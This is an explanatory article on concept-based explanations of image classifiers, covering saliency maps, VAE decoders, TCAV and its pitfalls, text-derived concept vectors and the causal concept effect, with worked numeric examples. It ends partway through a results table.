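# Explaining a Classifier with Concepts Learned Without Labels and Shown Through a Generative Decoder

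## What a concept explanation is and the tools it needs

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a probability for each of several classes. When the classifier is a neural network with millions of weights, nobody can tell from the weights why it assigned a picture to a particular class. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain such decisions in other ways. One kind of explanation, a concept explanation, consists of an aspect of the data above the level of single pixels (colour, stripes, the loop of a handwritten digit) and a measure of how much the classifier's output depends on it.

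A simple example is a classifier that sorts pictures by colour alone, where each picture shows one red or blue circle or square on a black background. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) use a colour classifier of this kind to introduce their method in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*. By their test, an aspect helps to explain the classifier if changing it while keeping the other aspects fixed changes the output. Colour passes this test and shape fails it, so anyone can check whether a method of explanation gives the right answer.

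### What a map of important pixels leaves out

A saliency map is a grid the size of the picture, with a number at each pixel for how strongly that pixel influences the output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, compute it from a gradient. If $S(I)$ is the classifier's score for a class and $I_0$ is the picture in question, they treat $S$ as roughly linear near $I_0$, with weights

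$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Each weight is the rate at which the score changes when one colour channel of one pixel changes. A colour pixel has three channels and so three weights, and the map keeps only the largest of their absolute values.

Suppose the score for "red" is the sum over all pixels of $R^2 - B^2$, where $R$ and $B$ are the pixel's red and blue values. For a red disc with $R = 1$ on a black background, the gradient is 2 in the red channel inside the disc and 0 everywhere else, so the map is a bright disc. For a blue disc of the same size, the gradient is −2 in the blue channel inside the disc. Taking the absolute value removes the minus sign, and taking the maximum over channels removes the information about which channel it came from, so the map is the same bright disc. The classifier puts the two pictures into opposite classes, but their maps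 are identical, and a reader who sees a bright disc may well conclude that the classifier is responding to roundness.

The map correctly shows that small changes to the background don't change the score. But it can't divide the credit between colour and shape, because both occupy the same pixels and each pixel gets one number. Keeping the sign and the channel would help in this toy case (a weight of +2 on red means that more red raises the score), but it would help much less with size or thickness, which don't belong to any particular pixel. *Explaining in Style* (2021) argues more generally that heatmaps do badly with attributes that have no fixed location, and that they show where a change would affect the output but not what the change should be. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that maps may also prime people to consider the highlighted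 features and discount important ones, such as colour or contrast, that a map can't highlight.

### The parts of a concept explanation

Explaining a classifier with concepts requires deciding where the concepts come from, how to measure their influence on the classifier's output, and how to show them to a person.

One can define a concept such as "red" by labelling a few hundred pictures as red or not red. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a concept as a function $c: \mathcal{X} \to [0,1]$ from inputs to a degree of presence, so that $c_{\text{red}}$ is 1 for a red circle and 0 for a blue one. Without labels, one can fit a model to the pictures, find a short list of numbers that suffices to describe them, and treat each number as a candidate concept. One of these numbers may happen to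 track colour.

Whether such a number counts as a "concept" is partly a matter of usage. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use the word only for attributes whose meaning a human has defined, while O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also use it, in quotation marks, for factors that a model has learned. Someone still has to work out what a learned factor represents. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) notes that unsupervised methods leave this to the stakeholders, and naming the discovered concepts is a separate step in the pipeline of *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformer networks. The case for learning concepts without labels is strongest where nobody could write the labels. In medical imaging, as *Explaining in Style* points out, people may not know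 which visual attributes matter, or may have no labelled examples of them.

The source of a concept also affects how to show it. A labelled concept already has a name, so the explanation of the toy classifier can be as short as "colour: large effect, shape: none". A learned factor has no name and has to be shown in pictures, usually with a factor sweep. This is a row of generated pictures in which one factor changes and the others stay fixed. One row would show a disc turning from blue to red while the class flips, and a second would show a circle turning into a square while the class stays the same.

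Bjøru and colleagues divide the problem differently, into three parts: the classifier, a mapping from concepts to data, and a causal model that connects the concepts to one another. The causal model isn't needed for coloured shapes, since changing a circle's colour doesn't change its shape. It might be needed for portraits, because age affects hair colour, and changing the age while the hair stays brown is a different experiment from changing the age and letting the hair go grey.

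### Encoders, decoders and the variational autoencoder

Learning concepts without labels requires a generative model, as do sweeps of any kind. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative model as a neural network that learns the probability distribution of a dataset well enough to produce new examples resembling it. The decoder is the most important part for explanation. It turns a code (the short list of numbers, or latent factors) into a picture, and an encoder does the reverse. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together so that the decoder recovers the encoder's input.

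A plain autoencoder makes a poor tool for sweeps. Nothing in its training stops the codes from gathering in isolated clusters, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, and a code from the empty space between clusters decodes to nonsense. A sweep from blue to red could pass straight through such a gap. The variational autoencoder (VAE) of Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, tries to prevent this by making everything probabilistic:

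- The prior, $p(z) = \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, is the distribution of codes before anyone has seen a picture. Each factor is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- The decoder, $p_\theta(x \mid z)$, gives the distribution of pictures $x$ that belong to a code $z$.
- The encoder, $q_\phi(z \mid x) = \mathcal{N}(\mu(x), \sigma^2(x))$, gives for each picture a mean and a spread for every factor, which together describe the codes the picture could have come from.

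Ideally training would maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the real pictures, but computing it means adding up over all possible codes. Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound instead:

$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z \mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x \mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

One estimates the first term by encoding a picture, drawing a code from the encoder's bell curves, decoding it and checking how well the result matches the original. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another, and it penalises use of the code. For a single factor the penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. A factor with mean 0 and spread 1 for every picture has no penalty and carries no information about the picture. A factor that the encoder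 places precisely, at $\mu = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, has a penalty of about 3.8. The optimiser will therefore use a factor only where the improvement in reconstruction outweighs the penalty. Colour meets this condition in the toy data, because without it the decoder's best output for every shape is a muddy purple.

The penalty also pulls the codes of all pictures towards the same region around zero, which should close the gaps. This matters because an explanation built on inputs that could never occur is worthless. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank would have approved his loan if he had made a negative number of late payments. A decoder guards against such explanations to the extent that it stays close to the data. Lai and colleagues mention two weaknesses of VAEs here, limited sharpness and a tendency to leave latent factors unused.

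Two other kinds of generative model can supply the decoder. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns codes into pictures, alongside a discriminator, which learns to tell those pictures from real ones. A GAN has no encoder, so *Explaining in Style* adds one to explain any given photograph.

A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed procedure that gradually adds noise to a picture until only noise remains. It can then turn fresh noise into a new picture. Generation takes many small steps, which makes it slow but also lets a user steer it along the way.

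None of these models guarantees that one factor means one thing. A code is disentangled if each factor controls a different aspect of the data. For a decoder $g$ of the coloured shapes this means that

$$\text{colour}\big(g(z_1, z_2)\big) \text{ depends only on } z_1, \qquad \text{shape}\big(g(z_1, z_2)\big) \text{ depends only on } z_2,$$

or the same with the two factors swapped. In an entangled code, raising $z_1$ might turn a blue square into a red circle. The class flips, and the viewer is back where the saliency map left him, unable to tell which of the two changes was responsible.

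### Information and intervention

To measure influence one needs a number that is large for colour and zero for shape. A common candidate is the mutual information between an aspect $U$ and the output $Y$,

$$I(U;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U),$$

where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Mutual information is thus the amount by which knowing $U$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. Let the dataset hold equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. The output is "red" half the time, which makes $H(Y)$ one bit. Knowing the colour removes all of that uncertainty, so $I(\text{colour};Y) = 1$. Knowing the shape removes none, so $I(\text{shape};Y) = 0$.

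The measure works so far. Now suppose we keep the same classifier but change the dataset, so that half of the pictures are still circles but 90% of the circles are red and 90% of the squares are blue. The classifier still ignores shape, but $I(\text{shape};Y)$ rises to 0.53 bits because mutual information measures association, and shape is now strongly associated with colour in the data.

The remedy is to intervene. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the idea with a lawn sprinkler. Someone who observes that the sprinkler ran for ten minutes learns something about the season, hence about the rain, hence about how slippery the pavement is by that route too. Someone who switches it on for ten minutes learns nothing about the season. The notation $do(u)$ stands for the second case: it sets a variable to the value $u$ and cuts its ties to whatever normally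 determines it. With $c$ for colour and $u$ for shape, the two quantities are

$$p(y \mid u) = \sum_c p(c \mid u)\, p(y \mid u, c), \qquad p(y \mid do(u)) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(y \mid u, c).$$

Observing a circle weights the colours by how often they occur among circles, while intervening to make the shape a circle weights them by how often they occur in the whole dataset, as if someone had redrawn every shape as a circle and kept its colour. In the lopsided dataset, the probability of the output "red" is 0.9 given an observed circle and 0.5 under $do(\text{circle})$. It is also 0.5 under $do(\text{square})$, so we correctly conclude that shape has no influence on the output.

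In a spreadsheet, an intervention means overwriting a column. In an image, changing a blue square to a blue circle requires generating a new picture, which is the decoder's second function. The intervention isolates a concept only as well as the code does. If $z_2$ changes shape but also slightly changes colour, which is a real danger when nearly all the circles in the training data are red, setting $z_2$ will make a classifier that uses only colour appear to respond to shape.

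### Local and global, post-hoc and built in

A local explanation concerns one input. For example, the classifier labelled this picture "red" because its colour factor is 1.3, and changing the factor to −1.3 would change the label to "blue". A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour across the data, such as that its output depends on colour but not shape. Some methods offer only one of the two. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that learned latent factors can provide both, since sweeping a factor shows its general effect and reading off its value for one picture explains that picture's classification.

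Both sorts of explanation can be post-hoc, meaning that they explain an existing classifier without changing it. The alternative is to build the concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model first computes a score for each concept ("red: 0.98, round: 0.03") and then computes the class from those scores alone. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note that such self-interpretable designs can't explain an arbitrary model that has already been trained. Post-hoc methods can, but their users need evidence that the explanation is faithful to the classifier, which a built-in design largely ensures by construction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues concede that doubts about faithfulness apply with some force to their own method, which explains one neural network using others that are also hard to understand.

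In 2017 and 2018 Been Kim and colleagues developed concept activation vectors, which use labelled examples to find a direction for a concept inside a trained network. In 2018 Oscar Li and colleagues, and separately David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, built autoencoders into networks that explain their own predictions. Michael Harradon and colleagues applied autoencoders to the activations of an existing network in the same year, but their method requires knowledge of the network's architecture. In 2020 O'Shaughnessy and colleagues introduced a method that requires neither this knowledge nor concept labels. They call the classifier a black box, which is a slight overstatement because their method needs the class probabilities and their gradients with respect to the input. It could not be applied directly to an online service that returns only the predicted class.

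## Concepts defined by labelled examples: concept activation vectors

A concept activation vector is a direction in a trained network's internal activations that represents a concept such as "striped". In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) find this direction from example pictures and use it to measure whether stripes raise the network's score for "zebra". Their method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), is post-hoc, but it requires access to an inner layer and to the gradients of the output with respect to that layer.

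### From example pictures to a score

Pick one layer $l$ of the network. Write $f_l(x)$ for the activations of picture $x$ in that layer, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit of class $k$ (the raw score, before conversion to a probability). For "striped" and "zebra" the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a set of striped pictures and a set of random pictures. They needn't come from the network's training data.
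2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at layer $l$.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector $v_C^l$ is the arrow of length 1 at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing to the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture, compute the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the zebra logit changes as the activations move along the arrow:

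$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l.$$

5. Report the share of the zebra pictures $X_k$ for which this rate is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{|X_k|} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

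Take a layer with only two activations. Suppose the striped pictures land around $(4, 5)$ and the random ones around $(1, 1)$, in round clouds of equal size. The best boundary crosses the line between the two centres at right angles, so its normal points along $(3, 4)$, or $(0.6, 0.8)$ once we scale it to length 1. Let the rest of the network compute the zebra logit as

$$h(a_1, a_2) = 2a_1 - 3\max(0,\, a_2 - 4).$$

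The max term is a rectified linear unit, a common source of non-linearity in such networks. A zebra picture at $(4, 2)$ has a logit of 8. Moving it 0.1 along the concept vector, to $(4.06, 2.08)$, raises the logit to 8.12, so $S = 1.2$. For a zebra picture at $(3, 6)$, the same step lowers the logit from 0 to −0.12, so $S = -1.2$. Zebra pictures at $(5, 1)$ and $(6, 3)$ also have $S = 1.2$. Three of the four pictures have positive $S$, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

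Without the max term, every picture would have the same derivative, so the score could only be 0 or 1. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves out any layer that has no non-linearity after it.

The score of 0.75 is the fraction of pictures with a positive derivative, not an effect size. Changing the 3 in the logit to 10 lowers the derivative for the picture at $(3, 6)$ from −1.2 to −6.8 and the average over the four pictures from 0.6 to −0.8, but the score stays at 0.75. Similarly, a concept that raises every zebra logit slightly gets a score of 1, the same as a concept that raises them all a lot. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use a measure that takes magnitude into account. The derivative also describes only an infinitesimal change in the activations. The method doesn't test the network on a picture of a zebra with fewer stripes.

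### Random concepts and relative vectors

A linear classifier can usually find a boundary between any two sets of pictures, even random ones, so even a meaningless concept gets a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time, and compute a score from each vector. They compare these scores with 0.5 using a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests, and discard concepts whose scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test removed it. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 vectors per concept and compare their scores with those of vectors trained to separate two random sets, because the average score of these random vectors is often, but not always, close to 0.5.

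The test is fairly easy to pass. If 500 scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of their mean is about 0.0045, so a mean of 0.52 lies more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also cannot detect a bias shared by the concept examples, because retraining replaces only the random pictures. If all the striped examples show outdoor scenes, all 500 vectors will partly represent "outdoors".

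Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To compare two such concepts, the analyst can train the linear classifier to separate one from the other instead of from random pictures, which gives a relative concept vector. Kim and colleagues did this with three textures, training on pictures of stripes against a combined set of dots and mesh.

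The score can change greatly depending on which pictures the concept is contrasted with. In the two-dimensional example, if dotted pictures lie around $(7, 1)$, the vector for stripes against dots is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The derivative of the zebra logit along this vector is negative for all four zebra pictures, so the score is 0, compared with 0.75 for stripes against random pictures. Yeh and colleagues therefore recommend relative vectors for ranking concepts against one another, not for deciding whether a concept matters at all.

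### Kim and colleagues' own tests

TCAV mostly gave the results one would hope for on GoogLeNet and a second classifier, Inception V3. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. Some results were less welcome, such as the high relevance of "female" to the class "apron". Agreement with common sense is weak evidence that TCAV works, since a method that only detected what usually appears alongside zebras would agree with it too. Kim and colleagues therefore also built a test case where they roughly knew the right answer.

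One test of concept activation vectors used pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each one. With no noise, every cab had the word "cab" at the bottom. At a noise level of 30%, each picture had a 30% chance of getting a random word instead. Four networks were trained at different noise levels, and each could learn to use the object, the caption or both. Their accuracy on pictures without captions served as the approximate ground truth for how much they relied on captions, because a network that relies on captions should do badly without them.

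For cabs, this accuracy and the object's TCAV score both stayed high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose with the noise. This match is encouraging, but Kim and colleagues show it only in graphs for two classes and don't measure it numerically. An object and a printed word are also much easier to tell apart than most pairs of concepts that people care about.

They then showed saliency maps for the networks with 0% and 100% noise to 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker did six tasks, one for every combination of three classes and two kinds of map. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps and rated, on 10-point scales, how important the object and the caption were to the network. Workers correctly identified the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be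 very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

This is evidence against saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people do better with TCAV, because no worker saw a TCAV score. Yeh and colleagues, in a review that Kim co-wrote, state that users with TCAV scores were almost always right, but the original paper reports no condition in which users saw those scores.

The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe). At level 4, concepts that doctors use for that level scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. At level 1, however, a type of aneurysm typical of a higher level also scored high. This is consistent with a known error, since the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the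 aneurysms less weight at level 1. They didn't report a corrected network, which would have tested this explanation of the error.

### What the label fixes

The examples give the concept its name, and people can look through them and agree on what they have in common. The direction is less certain to match that concept, because the linear classifier will use anything that helps separate the two sets. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on photographs of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits. A user who found this "CEO" vector important for some class would not know whether the network had responded to executives or to their clothes.

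Unbiased examples don't fully solve the problem. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that linear classifiers also pick up "distractor" signals, which are unrelated to the concept, when these help separate the classes. For example, suppose stripes add 1 to the first of two activations, while the lighting adds the same random amount to both. Subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the lighting, so the best classifier has the normal $(0.71, -0.71)$. But painting stripes on an object moves its activations along $(1, 0)$. If the logit is $a_1 + 3a_2$, its derivative is 1 in the true direction and −1.4 along the normal, so TCAV returns 0 instead of 1.

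To fix this, the paper proposes a pattern-based vector, which models the concept's signal instead of finding the direction that best separates the examples. The paper reports more accurate directions on bone-age X-rays, skin lesions and artificial birds. In the stripes-and-lighting case, subtracting the average activation without stripes from the average with stripes would recover $(1, 0)$. But no such correction can help when the concept always occurs together with something else.

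Nicolson and colleagues studied that situation with Elements, an artificial dataset in which each picture contains four objects of various colours, shapes and textures. When all combinations were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". When only triangles could be red, "red" also got a high score, although the class isn't defined by colour. Because the network classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles correctly, they infer that it probably didn't use red and that the score is misleading.

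They may well be right, but a network that gave red a small positive weight could also have classified all those pictures correctly. A striped red square would help settle this, but this version of the dataset has none. The study also found that vectors for different colours often point away from each other, so the "red" vector partly means "not blue" and "not green".

### The choice of examples and layer

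TCAV results depend heavily on where the labelled pictures come from. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one scene classifier using two standard collections of labelled pictures, ADE20k and Pascal. They trained vectors for the same 32 concepts on each collection and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08. A typical vector still separated pictures with and without its concept quite well, so poor classification doesn't explain the low similarity. The "rock" vectors had an AUC (the chance of ranking a random rock picture above a random picture without rocks) of 93% with ADE20k and 83% with Pascal, but the angle between them was slightly more than 90 degrees.

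One likely reason is that the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the classifier's training data but admit few suitable collections exist.

A concept vector also depends on which pictures are used as examples without the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and built vectors for the features that dermatologists look for, using 70 labelled pictures per concept. With random pictures as the negative set, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. With pictures that experts had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. They suspect that the vectors for these opposite concepts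 were similar because they shared a negative set.

The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. They were consistent across layers for many of the concepts, and irregular features scored high for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still conclude that neither set of vectors can produce meaningful scores for the medical concepts. Vectors that don't represent their labelled concepts can apparently produce plausible results quite easily.

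The analyst also has to choose a layer. Two vectors $u$ and $v$ in successive layers have the same effect only if the function $f$ between the layers satisfies $f(a + u) = f(a) + v$ for every activation $a$. Nicolson and colleagues prove that $f$ must then be the sum of a linear function and a periodic function with period $u$, which is unlikely for an ordinary layer. The scores for "cross" in one Elements class pointed in opposite directions in neighbouring layers, even though linear classifiers detected shapes in both layers with over 93% accuracy.

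Agreement between layers is scored from 1, when all layers fall on the same side of the random baseline, to 0, when they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. So layers usually agree, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, which means a three-to-one split or one closer to even.

A concept activation vector can also encode location. Examples with stripes only on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left", which is a defect if the analyst hasn't noticed but can be useful when intended. Nicolson and colleagues used such vectors to show that the network's response depended on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes and triangles on the left had high scores, while those for the right often scored no better than random vectors.

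### How many concepts, and which ones

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network can recognise beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked how well linear models could learn such concepts from the features of a standard network. On a precision measure that adjusts for how common each concept is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. For a dataset of bird species, the figures were 2.3% and 65.9%. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This rule seems a little too strict, because a network can combine many unreliable cues into a reliable decision. But the results are a good reason to distrust an explanation of "bathroom" in terms of screen doors, which the linear model could barely detect.

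They also asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a picture and to guess which of four classes the network had predicted. The explanations were weighted sums of concepts, not TCAV scores. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each class instead of explanations.

| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
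| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 s | not asked | 60.0% |

Participants took longer with more concepts and guessed no better. Even with eight concepts, their guesses were barely better than with the example pictures, given how widely individual results varied. When participants could choose a number of concepts between 4 and 64, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, whereas some existing methods use over a thousand.

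A short list of concepts may omit the one that matters most. A high TCAV score shows that a concept is related to the output, but not that the listed concepts suffice to explain it. Yeh and colleagues measure sufficiency with a completeness score, the share of the network's above-chance accuracy recoverable from the concepts alone. If the network's accuracy is 90%, chance accuracy is 50% and the concepts alone give 70%, completeness is 0.5.

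### Concept vectors from text

Collecting pictures for every concept is tedious, so several methods from 2024 use words instead. They rely on a vision-language model, usually CLIP, which was trained on captioned images to map pictures and phrases into a common space where their match can be measured. *TextCAVs* (2024) trains a linear map between CLIP's features and the classifier's, uses it to turn a phrase into a concept vector, and computes the same directional derivative as TCAV.

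Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LG-CAV*, instead have CLIP score about a thousand unlabelled pictures $R$ for a phrase such as "a photo of a skyscraper". They then train a vector $v_c$ in the classifier's own activation space to reproduce the scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{x \in R} \big(\cos(v_c, f(x)) - s_c(x)\big)^2,$$

where $s_c(x)$ is CLIP's score after rescaling to the mean and spread typical of the classifier. The rescaling turned out to be essential. In ResNet-18, a small image classifier, ordinary concept vectors identified their concepts in new pictures with 68.9% accuracy. The text-guided vectors managed only 67.2% without rescaling, 74.9% with it, and 77.5% after two further refinements.

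Huang and colleagues say that their method needs no labelled data, but these figures come from vectors that also used ten positive and ten negative labelled pictures per concept. The figures show that CLIP adds useful information to a small labelled set, not that it can replace one. They did leave out the labelled pictures when they used the vectors to fine-tune classifiers, which raised ResNet-18's ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 70.3%. This gain is modest, and it is only weak evidence that each vector matches its phrase.

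Their other measure of quality, how closely a vector aligns with the gradient of a related class, has a different weakness. A language model picks the related pairs from the names of concepts and classes, so a vector scores higher if it shows the classifier using the concepts that its class names suggest. But an explanation is supposed to establish whether the classifier really uses those concepts.

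A concept defined by text therefore still depends on labelled examples, but these are now in the vision-language model's training data. CLIP learned "striped" from captioned images, along with whatever else tends to appear in images with that caption. Testing a new concept takes much less work, but the analyst can no longer look through the examples and notice that they all show outdoor scenes.

CLIP's errors also affect methods that use it. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (2024) works in the opposite direction, using CLIP to choose names for existing concept vectors from 20,000 words. In a test on handwritten digits, where CLIP's accuracy is 87.2%, the method found fitting descriptions for nine of the ten vectors but chose "makefile" for the digit one.

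## The average causal effect of a labelled concept

Suppose cars and bicycles tend to appear in the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.8, but a classifier trained on them has learned to recognise bicycles without relying on cars. Editing the cars out of the bicycle pictures would hardly change its output. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* that many explanation methods, including TCAV, could still give "car" as a reason for "bicycle" because the two go together in the data. Been Kim, who led the work on TCAV, is one of the paper's co-authors. The paper proposes measuring how much the output changes when the cars appear or disappear and everything else stays the same.

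### A definition based on intervention

Goyal and colleagues treat concepts as causes of the picture. One process determines which concepts are present, and a second turns them into pixels:

$$(C_0, \ldots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \ldots, C_k, \epsilon_I).$$

Each $C_i$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and $\epsilon_C$ and $\epsilon_I$ are independent random noise. The correlation between cars and bicycles comes from $h$. An intervention overwrites $C_0$ after $h$ has set all the concepts and before $g$ produces the picture, so the other concepts keep their values. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is then

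$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)\big],$$

where $f(I)$ is the classifier's output. This is the ordinary average causal effect, with a concept in the role of the treatment. If the mean probability of "bicycle" is 0.52 when every picture has a car and 0.50 when none has, the effect of "car" is 0.02.

Without the two $do$ operators, the formula measures association, and Goyal and colleagues use this version as a baseline. In their simplest dataset, each picture contains one bar, the class is its orientation, and the concept is its colour, red or green. Suppose 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones are red, and the classifier uses only orientation and makes no mistakes. Then 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal, so the association between colour and the output "horizontal" is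 0.2, although the causal effect is 0.

For a concept with $N$ possible values, one picks a base value $b$ and averages the comparisons with all the others:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C_0, f, b) = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq b} \Big( \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = n)\big] - \mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = b)\big] \Big).$$

Goyal and colleagues write $1/N$ in front of the sum, probably by mistake, since the sum has $N-1$ terms. For a real picture, $b$ is the value the picture already has.

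An average can also hide effects. If a concept raises the output for half of the pictures and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, its average effect is zero. Comparing only two values of a concept also misses effects that occur only at values between them, which information flow would capture.

### Two estimators that use a labelled decoder

The definition requires pairs of pictures that differ in only one concept. A program that draws bars can produce them exactly, but photo datasets don't show the same street with and without a car. Goyal and colleagues therefore train a conditional VAE on the classifier's training data. Its encoder and decoder receive the concept label and the class label as extra inputs, so the latent code only needs to describe the rest of the picture.

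This is already an explanation through a generative decoder. The labels determine in advance which decoder input stands for colour, so nobody has to identify it afterwards from a factor sweep.

The decoder needs the class label so that changing a bar's colour doesn't also change its orientation. If 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical bars are red, a decoder that receives only the label "green" will nearly always draw a vertical bar, so switching the colour would switch the orientation too. With the class label held at "horizontal", the decoder has to draw a green horizontal bar, although it has seen very few of them.

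The first estimator, Dec-CaCE, uses only the decoder:

1. Draw a random latent code $z$ and choose a class label $l$.
2. Decode them twice, once with the concept set to 1 and once with it set to 0.
3. Run both pictures through the classifier and subtract the second output from the first.
4. Repeat with many codes and average the differences.

If $g_\theta$ is the decoder, the estimate from $n$ codes is

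$$\text{Dec-CaCE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( f\big(g_\theta(z_i, 1, l_i)\big) - f\big(g_\theta(z_i, 0, l_i)\big) \Big).$$

The second estimator, EncDec-CaCE, starts from a real picture. The encoder infers a latent code for it, the decoder produces a counterfactual image from that code with the concept flipped, and the estimate is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. In one example, a classifier was trained to tell women from men on data in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a portrait with glasses a probability of 0.88 for "woman". Removing the glasses with the VAE lowered the probability to 0.40, an effect of 0.48 for this picture. For a classifier trained on a 60/40 split, removing the glasses from another portrait lowered the probability only from 0.94 to 0.92.

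EncDec-CaCE can explain a single picture or a chosen set, such as the classifier's mistakes, which Dec-CaCE can't. But it compares a real picture with a decoded one, so if blur from the VAE changes the classifier's output, that change counts as part of the concept's effect. In Dec-CaCE both pictures come from the decoder, so much of this error should cancel.

### How close the estimates come

Goyal and colleagues varied how often the concept appears in each class and trained a new classifier for each setting. Besides the bars, they used COCO-Miniplaces and CelebA. COCO-Miniplaces contains photographs of bathrooms and showers, with or without a pasted object. CelebA contains celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as blonde hair, and the classes were "woman" and "man". The percentages in the table are the concept's frequencies in the two classes.

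| Data and concept frequencies | Reference effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE | Association | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object, 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
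| Pasted object, 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object, 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Blonde hair, 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
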